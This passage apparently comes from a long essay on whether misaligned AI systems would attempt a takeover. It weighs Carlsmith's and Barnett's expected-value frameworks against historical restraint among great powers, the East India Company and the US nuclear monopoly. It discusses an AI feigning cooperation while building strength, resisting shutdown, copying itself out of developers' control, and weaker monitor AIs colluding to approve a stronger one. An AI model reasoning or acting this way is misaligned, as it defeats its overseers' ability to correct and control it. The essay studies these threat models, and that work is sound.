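The three cases set the value of failure at 0, but failure could be much worse. Barnett points out that others could expose the agent's plan, catch it trying to coordinate with other AI systems or defeat it in the war, and then shut it down and penalise it heavily. If the agent that needed only a 1 per cent chance valued failure at −100, it would need a chance of more than 101/200, or 50.5 per cent. For AI systems that might lose, the fear of failure could therefore matter as much as a generous peaceful offer.

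But the risk of failure deters an agent only if failing would leave it worse off than not trying. Suppose an agent expects its developers to retrain it next week whatever it does, and it values this outcome at 0. Both B and F are then 0, and if C is also 0, so is the threshold. Such an agent would gain by attempting a takeover with any chance of success. The threat of shutdown can deter a misaligned agent only if developers let it keep something it values when it behaves well. Carlsmith notes that people can try to make the peaceful option more satisfying for an AI, and that they may also have moral reasons to do so.

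### Barnett's case for trade

Barnett argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that misaligned AI systems would probably have a fairly good peaceful option. He expects no single AI to be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. AI systems would instead campaign for legal rights, take jobs and exchange their labour for property, and people would gain from trading with them. In reply to Carlsmith, he adds that an AI could sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips with the earnings. A war would destroy much of what the AI wanted to capture. It would also set the AI against everyone whose goals a takeover would hinder, including other AI systems that don't care about people either.

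Barnett's claim that a takeover could be easy and still irrational comes from a short post of his, which he cites in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's framework. In the post, an agent can either take over the world and steal everyone's property or become very rich within a system of trade and law. He argues that even a small loss along the way could make the theft a mistake, because the gains from taking over, compared with those from compromise, can shrink as takeover becomes easier. In the third case in the table, for example, the agent would certainly win, but it would gain only 2 units by winning and lose 3 in the process.

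The gains from taking over may shrink because other people can see how strong the agent is. If they know it could seize nearly everything, they have reason to offer it a great deal not to. Suppose they settle on 98 per cent of the world's resources. Even the agent that calculates pi, which has no diminishing returns, would then accept peace if taking over meant losing the equivalent of 3 per cent.

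However, this settlement would leave everyone else with 2 per cent. A value of 98 for B is reassuring if the agent is nearly satisfied with a small share, but much less so if it gets 98 per cent of everything. The second case could amount to the lawful disempowerment that Barnett finds acceptable. Another participant in the discussion worried that AI systems that owned almost everything might decide that people used too many resources, then reduce their rights and numbers by legal means until a small population remained in something like a nature reserve.

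### What can people offer?

Trade doesn't require shared values. A shopkeeper who doesn't care about paperclips can sell steel to a customer who wants them, and differing values can even make a bargain easier. *Gains from trade through compromise* gives the example of animal welfarists, who want to get rid of wild animals that suffer, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If they fought it out, each would have an expected value of 50, on a scale where complete victory is worth 100. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and to keep some copies of everything for diversity. If the ecologists also value this outcome at 60, each side gets 60 for certain.

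With C and F at 0, a side that can have 60 peacefully will fight only if its chance of winning is better than 60 per cent. Neither side's chance is that high, so both accept the agreement. They would accept even if they didn't dislike risk, because each gets more from the agreement than it could expect from fighting. But a side with a 90 per cent chance of winning would reject these terms and demand better ones, as would an AI that was almost certain to defeat us.

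A powerful AI might also have little interest in anything we could sell. According to the theory of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from leaving the typing to him, because it frees her to operate. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* replies that the theory assumes both parties go on existing and keep what they have. The theory doesn't imply that people could use $77 worth of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with the same sunlight. Horses can do useful work too, but their work isn't always worth the price of the hay they need to live, and owners have sent some of them to the glue factory.

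Suppose people use a piece of land to produce goods worth 10 to an AI and consume 6 of that, leaving 4 to trade. If the AI could produce 100 on the same land, taking the land would gain it 96 more than trading would. The AI would still trade if it would lose more than 96 in taking the land, perhaps because people or their allies could put up a serious fight. The argument about horses is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks the benefits of trade alone would protect us. It doesn't answer Barnett's point about the losses from war, because horses can't resist their owners in any organised way.

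Another commenter objected that Barnett's arguments about the downsides of violence would apply equally to our ancestors and the Neanderthals. Our ancestors also risked injury if they fought, and they could have traded instead, yet the Neanderthals died out, largely because of what our ancestors did. The example supports the commenter's point about AI, that a weaker group can lose everything without any single violent event, though it doesn't show that our ancestors ever chose to eliminate the Neanderthals.

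### Would a misaligned agent value peace at all?

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's framework guessed that misaligned AI systems would value peaceful alternatives to taking over at very close to zero, because their values would have essentially no overlap with ours. The critic also doubted that people could compensate for this by successfully promising such an AI a share of the future if it cooperated.

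If the agent's goals don't overlap with ours at all, a flourishing human civilisation adds nothing to B, which removes one reason for restraint. But the agent could still use its own share of the resources for its own goals, so B would be near zero only if that share were tiny compared with what it could take, or if the agent couldn't reliably keep it.

The second possibility is a serious problem for Barnett. The peaceful future he describes depends on AIs having property rights and legal personhood. Without them, an AI can't keep its wages or prevent its developers from retraining it. If it doubts it will ever get these rights, it has little reason to give up a decent chance of a takeover for them. A promise to grant them in return for not taking over is easier to believe if the people making it have kept similar promises, but nobody has yet had to keep such a promise to a superintelligent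 AI.

The critic also thought, much as Bostrom did, that an agent's peaceful behaviour might be part of a longer plan. If people tried to ensure that the agent's best plan looked harmless, they might get one that looked harmless but shifted the balance of power in its favour. The inequality applies to only one decision at a time, so it doesn't rule this out. Suppose T is 100, B is 50, and C and F are 0. The agent then needs a chance of success above 50 per cent, so it will hold back today if its chance is 40 per cent. But if it can raise that chance to 95 per cent by working quietly for two years, it can then expect 95 from an attempt, and it may be cooperating now only to reach that point.

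### Why easy takeover is a special case

The classic argument for AI risk, as Carlsmith reconstructs it from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depends on takeover being very easy. An agent that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure, and with many routes to choose from, it can find one that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. In the inequality, p is then close to 1 and C is close to 0, so the agent does better by attempting takeover whenever T is noticeably greater than B. This is why, as Carlsmith observes, the argument needs only a very weak form of instrumental convergence. He extends it to groups of AI systems that could easily coordinate a takeover. It also extends to systems that could each easily escape human control on their own, if the combined result would disempower humanity.

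For the agent that wants at least one paperclip, a takeover would have to be almost free of risk. The agent is already 99.9999 per cent sure that it has made its paperclip. Suppose control of the world would raise this to 99.99995 per cent, while a failed attempt would lead people to destroy the paperclip. Even if the agent didn't mind the effort, it would gain by attempting a takeover only if its chance of failure was below about one in two million. Carlsmith makes the same point with a 1 per cent risk of failure, which is about 20,000 times that limit.

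Even an easy takeover may not be better than every peaceful alternative. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with his family and make a single paperclip. If taking over the world means leaving home for a month to hack and build factories, he could reasonably stay home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. A defender of the argument can reply that a sufficiently powerful agent could take over without leaving its family, just as it could take the kingdom without damaging it. But this reply assumes even more power than before, and, as Tarsney noted, an agent that already expects very good results may not be tempted even by near-absolute power.

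Carlsmith acknowledges that Bostrom and Yudkowsky both give reasons to expect superintelligent systems to be powerful enough to take over easily. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first such system would have that power if AI capabilities advanced extremely quickly. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because many slightly weaker AI systems would probably exist by then and might help restrain the more powerful one.

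### Below that level

If takeover is harder, all five factors matter. Suppose T is 100, F is −20, B is 30 and C is 10. The agent needs a chance of success above 60/120, or 50 per cent. If its actual chance is 45 per cent, it won't attempt a takeover. But if it finds an equally promising route that it doesn't mind using, C falls to 0 and the threshold falls to about 42 per cent, so it will. If people then offered it a peaceful future worth 40 instead of 30, the threshold would return to 50 per cent and the agent would hold back. We can therefore predict very little about whether this agent will attempt a takeover from knowing only that power would be useful to it.

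This is why Carlsmith offers only a list of challenges for these weaker systems, such as controlling what an agent wants, limiting what it can do and making sure it gains enough from cooperating. When takeover is easier, a smaller mistake is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

The same comparison applies to smaller grabs for power, such as an agent resisting shutdown or copying itself to computers outside its developers' control. These may tempt an agent that would never attempt a takeover, because it often loses less if it fails. Suppose an agent values its present situation at 50, the same situation with some stolen computing power at 52, and the closer supervision that would follow a failed theft at 49. If it has no objection to stealing, it needs a better than one in three chance of success. To attempt a takeover from the same situation, with T at 100 and both F and C at 0, it would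 need a better than even chance.

Carlsmith also cares about these weaker systems because they could help people make stronger ones safe, for example by improving computer security or doing alignment research. The critic who expected no overlap in values doubted that we could rely on this. A misaligned AI would help only if it expected more from a fair reward afterwards than from its chance of taking over, and an AI with a central role in building its successors might have many opportunities to improve that chance.

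## What has kept powerful countries from conquering the world?

A country might leave others alone because it doesn't want to rule them, or because it expects conquest to fail or to bring losses that outweigh the gains. Barnett is correct that large countries rarely attempt world domination, but this is much stronger evidence against the argument about AI if those countries hold back even when they could win easily.

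### Do great powers want to dominate?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that even a very powerful country has a reason to seek more power. In his view, no world government protects countries from one another, so each has to look after its own survival, and the safest position is to be far stronger than everyone else. Political scientists call this view offensive realism. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, gives Mearsheimer's two reasons why a balance with other powers is never enough. A country can't tell how large a lead would make it safe, and it can't predict how strong its rivals will be in ten or twenty years.

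Mearsheimer's offensive realism is probably the closest thing to instrumental convergence in the study of international politics. Countries may want quite different things, but they all need to survive, and power helps them do so. Yet Mearsheimer doesn't predict attempts at world conquest. He holds that every state would like to dominate all the others, but that the difficulty of sending armies across oceans limits them to dominating their own region (*Offensive Realism*, America). He thinks only the United States has managed even that, and Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) argue that it has a vital interest in preventing China from dominating East Asia. He also doesn't think that every state is always trying to dominate its region, because most lack the capacity and could lose the position they already have if they tried to expand (*The Best Defense*, The National Interest).

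Defensive realists also start from the lack of a world government, but conclude that countries mostly need enough power to be secure. According to the literary journal VQR, Kenneth Waltz, unlike Mearsheimer, thought that a state could be content with its position while the balance of power preserved peace. On this view, expansion tends to be self-defeating because it frightens other countries into an alliance. Suppose one country has 30 units of military strength and six neighbours have 15 each. It could defeat any of them alone. If it conquers one and absorbs all of its strength, it has 45, but the remaining five have 75 between them and now have a strong reason to ally against it.

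Both theories explain the absence of world conquest mainly by the prospect of failure, so neither gives much support to the idea that powerful countries don't want to conquer the world. Rosecrance (2011) objects in *War and Peace* that states sometimes don't use capabilities they clearly have, for reasons that include democracy, ideology and economic ties. Mearsheimer could reply that a country that holds back must have judged the risks too high. But unless we can measure a country's capacity independently of its behavior, this reply would let him explain away any evidence of restraint.

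### Why peace usually beats war

Countries that would take everything from each other if they could can still have good reason not to fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war harms both sides. Whatever the result, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and sparing their soldiers and cities.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole territory in a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. The stronger can therefore expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and the weaker can expect 30 − 10 = 20. The stronger will accept any division that gives it more than 60. The weaker will accept any division that leaves it more than 20, which means giving the stronger less than 80. Any division that gives the stronger between 60 and 80 is therefore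 better for both countries than war.

More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, the stronger side wins with probability p, and the losses from fighting are c₁ for the stronger side and c₂ for the weaker. Then both prefer to war any division that gives the stronger side between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range is c₁ + c₂ wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. It is wider still if the two sides dislike risk. Fearon thinks most leaders do, because they could lose their country in a war, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

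The resulting peace can be very unequal, like the settlement that gave an AI agent 98 per cent of the world's resources. A side that is almost certain to win a war can demand almost everything at stake, so a powerful country can get most of what conquest would bring without conquering anyone. When Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956, for example, they installed a friendlier government and left the border unchanged.

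### Why countries fight anyway

If an agreement that is better than war nearly always exists, we need to explain why wars happen. Fearon considers three explanations that don't require anyone to be irrational, and finds two of them convincing.

The first is private information. Suppose the stronger country thinks its chance of winning is 90 per cent, while the weaker thinks its own chance is 50 per cent. With the same costs as before, the stronger will insist on at least 80 and the weaker on at least 40, but there is only 100 to divide. They could compare what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had excellent intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't prove its strength without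 revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

Fearon is less convinced by the second explanation, that some stakes can't be divided, because countries can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne. Two candidates couldn't both be king at once, but in principle they could even have taken turns. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that both sides can prefer a peaceful settlement even when the stakes are indivisible. For instance, they could draw lots for a throne worth 100, giving the stronger side a 70 per cent chance. The draw would be worth 70 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker, while a war would be worth 60 and 20. But the loser would have to accept the result of the draw.

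Broken promises are also at the centre of the third explanation, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose two countries share an income of 100 a year for ten years, and a war would settle for good who gets it. One has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, but this will fall to 30 per cent after the first year because its rival is growing. A war would cost each of them 100 in total. The declining country faces these possibilities:

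| What happens | What the declining country can expect over ten years |
|---|---|
| It fights now | 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600 |
| It receives 65 every year | 650 |
| It receives all 100 in the first year, then only what it could get by fighting for the other nine years | 100 + (0.3 × 900 − 100) = 270 |

A deal giving the declining country a steady 65 a year would suit both countries, since the rising one would get 350 in total instead of the 200 it could expect from a war now. But once the balance has shifted, the rising country can demand more, and nobody can force it to keep to the deal. The declining country foresees this and attacks immediately. As Fearon points out, it may do so even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it would then have to accept.

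Fearon thinks similar fears made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Such fears may also explain why Finland refused in 1939 to give up a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. Powell traces several problems of this kind to large and rapid shifts in power.

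A war therefore doesn't show that the attacker wanted to dominate anyone. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war rather than a war of conquest. Peace doesn't show that countries lack that desire either, because even two very greedy countries could have settled on terms that both preferred to fighting.

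### What raises the price of conquest

Nuclear weapons can make a war do far more damage to a country than winning it is worth. If a nuclear exchange would do 1,000 units of damage to each side in a dispute over something worth 100, even a country that was certain to win would end up 900 worse off. But this deterrence protects only countries that can retaliate or have an ally that would. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) contrasts Kuwait, where a coalition led by the United States drove out the Iraqi army, with Ukraine, where no coalition has fought Russia, which has nuclear weapons and is much more powerful than Iraq was. Nuclear deterrence also can't explain why nobody conquered the world before 1945.

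Conquered people are also hard to rule. About half the states that have lost their independence to force since 1816 later regained it, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of whether they did. She adds that few occupations have achieved the occupier's long-term political aims. But how much this matters depends on what the conqueror wants. A government that needs taxes, workers and obedience from the population has to rule it. Settlers in North America and Australia mainly wanted land, and they pushed out or killed many of the people who lived there instead of governing them.

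Trade reduces what a country can gain by conquest, because the country can buy its neighbour's oil or grain without ruling the neighbour. Fazal thinks this contributed to the decline of conquest after 1945. Trade did not prevent war in 1914, even though the European powers traded heavily with one another. It also failed to protect many weaker states in earlier centuries. African and Asian states that had commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to disappear than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that had formal diplomatic relations with them. But the imperial powers may have established diplomatic relations mainly with countries they didn't intend to conquer, so this doesn't prove that those relations protected anyone.

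Opposition at home can end a war that an army could continue. France left Algeria in 1962 and American troops left Vietnam in 1973, after much of the public in each country had stopped supporting the war. But the people who decide on a war are often not the people who suffer its consequences, and Fearon deliberately leaves such cases out of his model. Some people inside a government may also want conquest more than the government as a whole does. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that many seizures of small territories since 1945 stem from officers' career ambitions, and that the value of the land usually can't explain them.

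### Conquest since 1945

From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared about once every three years, according to Fazal, although the world then had only about a third as many states as it has now. At the same rate per state, one would now disappear every year, but conquests of whole countries have become very rare. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 but could not keep it. Fazal also counts some occupations as violent state deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, because she considers a state dead when it loses control of its foreign policy. The United States didn't try to annex either country.

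Fazal attributes most of the decline to a norm against taking territory by force, which governments wrote into the United Nations Charter and the founding documents of several regional organisations. She says some states follow the norm because they have no territorial ambitions, and others because they have absorbed it so thoroughly that breaking it has become unthinkable. Still others value stability or fear punishment. Only the first two groups lack the desire to conquer. A state that merely fears punishment might return to conquest if it became strong enough to ignore the threat.

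The political scientist Dan Altman doubts that the norm has done much to prevent conquest. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses new data to show that attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, while attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a country attempting conquest often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area and tries to avoid a war. Altman calls this a fait accompli, and his slides for NSI (2018) give Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as an example. The attacker hopes that its opponent will give way rather than escalate, and often chooses places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

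These small seizures haven't declined, as they should have if a norm against taking territory were the main restraint. Partly for this reason, Altman concludes that countries are avoiding aggression likely to lead to war, and that conquest has changed because war has declined. According to the Dickey Center (2026), his book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and finds the same shift towards small seizures.

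Altman's evidence gives good reason to doubt that a lack of desire explains most of the restraint. Countries that take land when they expect to get away with it are much like the person in Carlsmith's example who crosses the street for a cheque, except that the countries are taking something that belongs to someone else. But Altman's data cover territories that countries tried to take. Strong countries have also left many weakly defended islands and border regions alone, and we would need to count those too to know how often they pass up such opportunities.

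Conflicts between states have become more common recently. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded eight in 2025, up from two in 2023 and more than in any other year since its records began in 1946. Including conflicts within states, the total was 65, also a record. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, though Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, uses UCDP data to count more than 255,000 deaths.

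These figures weaken any claim that countries have outgrown war, but they don't show a return to conquering whole countries. WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally* (2026) lists the eight conflicts, which include Thailand's with Cambodia, Israel's with Iran and a brief one between India and Pakistan. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) observes that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was the exception, because it was an attempt to capture an entire sovereign country. It warns that other powers may be more tempted to try the same if Russia keeps the territory it has taken.

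### Failed attempts to rule a continent

Some rulers have wanted to conquer far more than a border province. By 1812 Napoleon ruled or dominated most of Europe between Spain and Russia. By the end of 1941 Nazi Germany controlled most of the continent from the Atlantic coast to the approaches to Moscow. Both lost to alliances whose members had little in common except the enemy. They failed for lack of ability rather than desire, roughly as defensive realists would expect.

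Historians disagree about how ambitious Napoleon, Hitler and Germany's leaders in 1914 were. Some think Napoleon could never have stopped, while others attribute his wars more to the hostility of Britain and the European monarchies. They also disagree about whether Hitler ultimately wanted to rule the world or only a European empire. The First World War is even more contested. Some historians follow Fritz Fischer in arguing that German leaders wanted the war, while others think they mainly feared Russia's growth.

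These cases show that a few great powers do try to dominate on a very large scale, and that others can stop them. But opposing alliances don't always form in time. The Chinese state of Qin conquered its last major rival in 221 BC, after its rivals had repeatedly failed to hold a coalition together, and Rome eventually controlled the whole Mediterranean coast. Bids to dominate Europe may have failed in large part because it had so many strong states. In the earlier example of a country with 30 units of strength, the neighbours are safe if they combine, but if each waits for the others to act, the country can defeat them one at a time.

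### The East India Company and colonial conquest

European states often had a much larger advantage in power when they fought outside Europe, and they conquered vast areas there. By 1914 they had divided up nearly all of Africa, with Ethiopia and Liberia the main exceptions. The conquerors were ordinary people with families, religions and consciences. Many of them believed they were improving the places they ruled, so having values about other people's welfare doesn't necessarily restrain anyone.

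The English East India Company is a strong counterexample to the idea that companies are naturally harmless. Merchants founded it in 1600 to trade in Asia. After its army won the battle of Plassey in 1757, it gained control over Bengal, and in 1765 it got the right to collect the province's taxes. The taxes paid for soldiers, who could win more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century the company had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian, and by the 1850s it ruled or dominated almost the whole subcontinent.

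Treaties didn't reliably protect the East India Company's neighbours. Fazal notes that Britain had treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and that many Indian leaders took these as recognition of their states' independence. The Company had annexed all three by 1854.

European technology only partly explains the East India Company's rise to power in India. The southern state of Mysore had good artillery and heavily defeated a Company force in 1780. The Company also had better access to credit, could hire Indian soldiers and faced rivals who often fought one another. Historians disagree about how much each of these mattered. The Company fought its way to power over about a century and might have lost several of its wars, so the case doesn't show what happens when one side can take over with almost no risk.

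Historians also dispute whether anyone intended the result. In 1883 J. R. Seeley suggested that Britain had acquired its empire in a fit of absence of mind. Others emphasise that officers and officials in India could win promotion, prize money and land revenue by expanding. The Company's directors in London often objected to their wars because of the expense, and Parliament declared in 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were against the nation's policy, but the conquests continued. An organisation can therefore take over a subcontinent without an overall plan, as long as enough of its members gain from each step and nobody can stop them.

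Even the East India Company, a very successful conqueror, left much of India unconquered. Several hundred Indian princes kept their thrones under British supervision, which was cheaper than replacing them. After the rebellion of 1857, the British government took over from the Company and largely stopped annexing the princes' territories. Elsewhere, imperial powers sometimes protected weak states from each other. Around 1900, for example, several professed support for China's territorial integrity while holding ports and privileges there. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, examines this kind of non-conquest in nineteenth-century imperialism, and his title suggests that it required little respect for the weaker state.

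Colonial history is therefore strong evidence against the claim that powerful agents with human values will leave weaker ones alone. It supports the narrower claim that they conquer when the gains are attractive and the resistance is manageable, but it doesn't show that they want to rule everyone regardless of what they would gain or lose.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It also had the world's largest economy, and the war had left its cities almost untouched. If power led countries to attempt world domination, the United States had an excellent opportunity to do so in these years. Instead, it cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by the middle of 1947. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but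 it wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

However, the monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender. American planners also expected that the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. The United States would still have had to occupy any countries it defeated.

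It also had a very good peaceful alternative. Even leaders who badly wanted to rule the world could have preferred it to a war they might lose, so we can't infer what they wanted from their refusal alone.

Some officers and commentators favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening it with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. NSC 68, a major policy paper of April 1950, rejected a preventive attack on the grounds that it would probably not force the Soviet leaders to give in and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant. Historians still disagree about which consideration mattered more, and about how restrained the United States was, since it acquired bases and influence across much of the world in these years. But many of the governments concerned wanted its protection, and it returned self-government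 to West Germany and Japan within about a decade.

Canada is a better test of desire, because it had no bomb and could not have stopped an American invasion in the late 1940s. The American government made no attempt to take it, and fear of defeat can't explain why. The two countries traded freely enough that annexation would have gained the United States little, and an attack on a friendly democracy would have appalled most Americans. So a very strong country can leave a much weaker one alone when peace already gives it most of what it wants and its people see the neighbour as a friend. In the nineteenth century, Native American nations were also weaker neighbours of the United States, but they held land that settlers wanted, and few Americans regarded them as equals. The United States broke many of its treaties with them and took most of their land.

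## Would the same restraints hold for AI systems?

Great powers have often held back from conquest because other countries could ally against them, their own soldiers and subjects could refuse to cooperate, a failed war could ruin them, or trade gave them much of what they wanted anyway. Some of these restraints could be much weaker for AI systems.

### Rivals that can catch up

An ambitious country has to reckon with the combined strength of its rivals. In the earlier example, a country with 30 units of military strength could defeat any one of its six neighbours, but together they had 90. Their combined strength protects them only if they have time to form an alliance. They often do, because a country needs about twenty years to raise a soldier and may need even longer to build up its industry. But an AI system can copy itself as fast as it can get computers to run the copies on. If the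 country in the example could double its strength every month, it would have 120 units after two months, perhaps before its neighbours had formed an alliance.

But the people and AI systems that could restrain a superintelligent agent might become more powerful as well. Carlsmith expects slightly weaker AI systems to exist before the first such agent, and these could already have helped its developers improve their computer security and test their measures for monitoring it. Unless one project were far ahead, rival companies' systems would be improving quickly too. Carlsmith also thinks it is unclear how much of an advantage superintelligence would give over many fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat more intelligent than people.

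### Depending on AI systems for protection

Rival AI systems protect people only as long as they continue to side with people. The classic argument is about a single system with a decisive strategic advantage, but Carlsmith treats this as an extreme case of what he calls a global vulnerability condition. Humanity is in this condition if its control depends on successfully restricting what AI systems can do, on the systems choosing not to seek power when they have a real chance of getting it, or on a combination of the two.

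Suppose a company has one very capable AI agent and uses five weaker ones to check its work. The strong agent can't take over alone, because the others would raise the alarm, so it doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage. But if the five decided to approve whatever it did, the staff might have no other way to notice that something was wrong.

Many governments are in a similar position with their own armies. Civilians could not defeat the army if it rebelled, and they stay in charge largely because soldiers don't want to seize power or don't expect enough others to join them. Civilian control often lasts for generations, but armies have also overthrown many governments.

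Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent a single AI system from having a decisive strategic advantage. He is less hopeful about avoiding global vulnerability altogether, because people would probably need other powerful AI systems to restrain the strongest one. But people would have some protection that doesn't depend on the goodwill of AI agents. For example, they could use an AI tool without long-term goals to search code for security holes, since the task doesn't require such goals. They would also have conventional software they can verify, and they would start out with most of the world's infrastructure. In some areas defence may be easier than attack, which would let a weaker system hold off a stronger one.

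### Would AI systems act together?

A general planning a coup needs many people's help, and any of them could report him. Suppose he needs 100 people and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting him. The chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent. If he could instead use 100 copies of a single AI model, and they all made the same decision, the chance would be only 5 per cent.

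Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that copies of an AI system that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. This would remove a restraint that every government and company faces. But Carlsmith warns that copies may not share their goals. Each might want power for itself, like the clones of a psychopathic egoist. Developers could also monitor what the copies send each other. And if the copies do make the same decision, they may all refuse to take part in a takeover. Using many copies of one model therefore makes people's safety depend heavily on whether its training went well.

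AI systems from different companies are more like separate countries. If two systems with different goals could take over only by working together, they would have to share what they won, so the takeover would be worth less to each. Each would also have to trust the other not to seize everything afterwards, the kind of commitment problem that Fearon found behind many wars. Carlsmith adds that anyone who predicts such an alliance has to explain why the AI systems would prefer it to working with people who kept a meaningful share of power.

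AI systems can also be dangerous together without forming an alliance. If one company's model escapes human control and people turn to another company's model for help, the second might escape too, for its own reasons. People would then have to deal with both at once. This is less likely if the companies train their models in very different ways, and a longer gap between the two escapes would give people more time to deal with the first.

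### Human labour

AI systems currently depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres. A conqueror who drives away the local population can bring in settlers to do the work that population did, but an AI system that got rid of everyone would need machines that could do a wide range of physical work, including building more of themselves.

This restraint will weaken if robots take over that work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to develop them. The people who own factories and power stations can decide how far to automate them, but those who keep human workers may lose business to competitors that automate. Until machines can do the work, a misaligned agent that needs people has a reason to wait, but not necessarily to give up its plans. Its dependence would also protect people's lives better than their freedom. The East India Company, for example,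 relied on Indian soldiers and taxpayers throughout its rule in India.

### Death and punishment

Leaders who start a war and lose it may lose their country or their lives, but a threat to destroy one computer may not deter an AI system with copies in many places. Still, after a failed takeover, people might delete or retrain every copy they could find, and most copies would probably be on computers that people own. An agent that cared about the future would then have almost nothing left working toward its goals.

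Salib and Goldstein mention a drastic way to deter AI systems that would otherwise expect to win. People could build a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI systems value if they took over. As with nuclear deterrence, one danger is that the system might go off by mistake.

Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law the threat of punishment would not deter misaligned AI systems, because the systems would expect people to shut them down no matter how they behaved.

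### How legal rights could make peace pay

The law treats an AI system as property. It can't own anything or make an enforceable contract, and its owner may delete it at any time. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to delete and replace even partly misaligned systems, because a system that shares 80 per cent of its owner's goals is much more valuable than one that shares 40 per cent. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have another reason to shut it down. The owner benefits from replacing the system, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

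The model is a game between people and AI systems. For people, attacking means doing anything that stops the AI systems from pursuing their goals, including shutting them down or retraining them. The model covers AI systems that might defeat humanity but aren't certain to. Its numbers are only illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
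| AI systems leave people alone | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI systems do better by attacking, whatever people do. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people don't. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would have had if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

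One possible solution is to prohibit companies from deleting AI systems or changing their goals without consent, while still letting people make the systems work for them. Suppose this raised a system's payoff from obeying from 0 to 1,500 and lowered people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The system would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people would prefer using the system to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

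Salib and Goldstein show that this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, people would have to give the AI systems more than 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave people with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the systems alone, and the systems would then do better to attack. AI systems might also doubt that the protection would last, because people would give something up by honouring it. People who expected the systems to become stronger would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

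Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, which companies already have. An AI system could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power, which it could use for its own goals. Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a series of contracts, each for one vaccine.

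In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a one-sided attack. People gain from these trades too, so they have a reason to keep respecting the AI systems' rights. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI system with property has something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it.

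The calculation depends on how much each side values later trades. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed to make peace the better choice. This holds only if the discounting is mild. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so a side that expected to get away with an attack would still prefer to attack.

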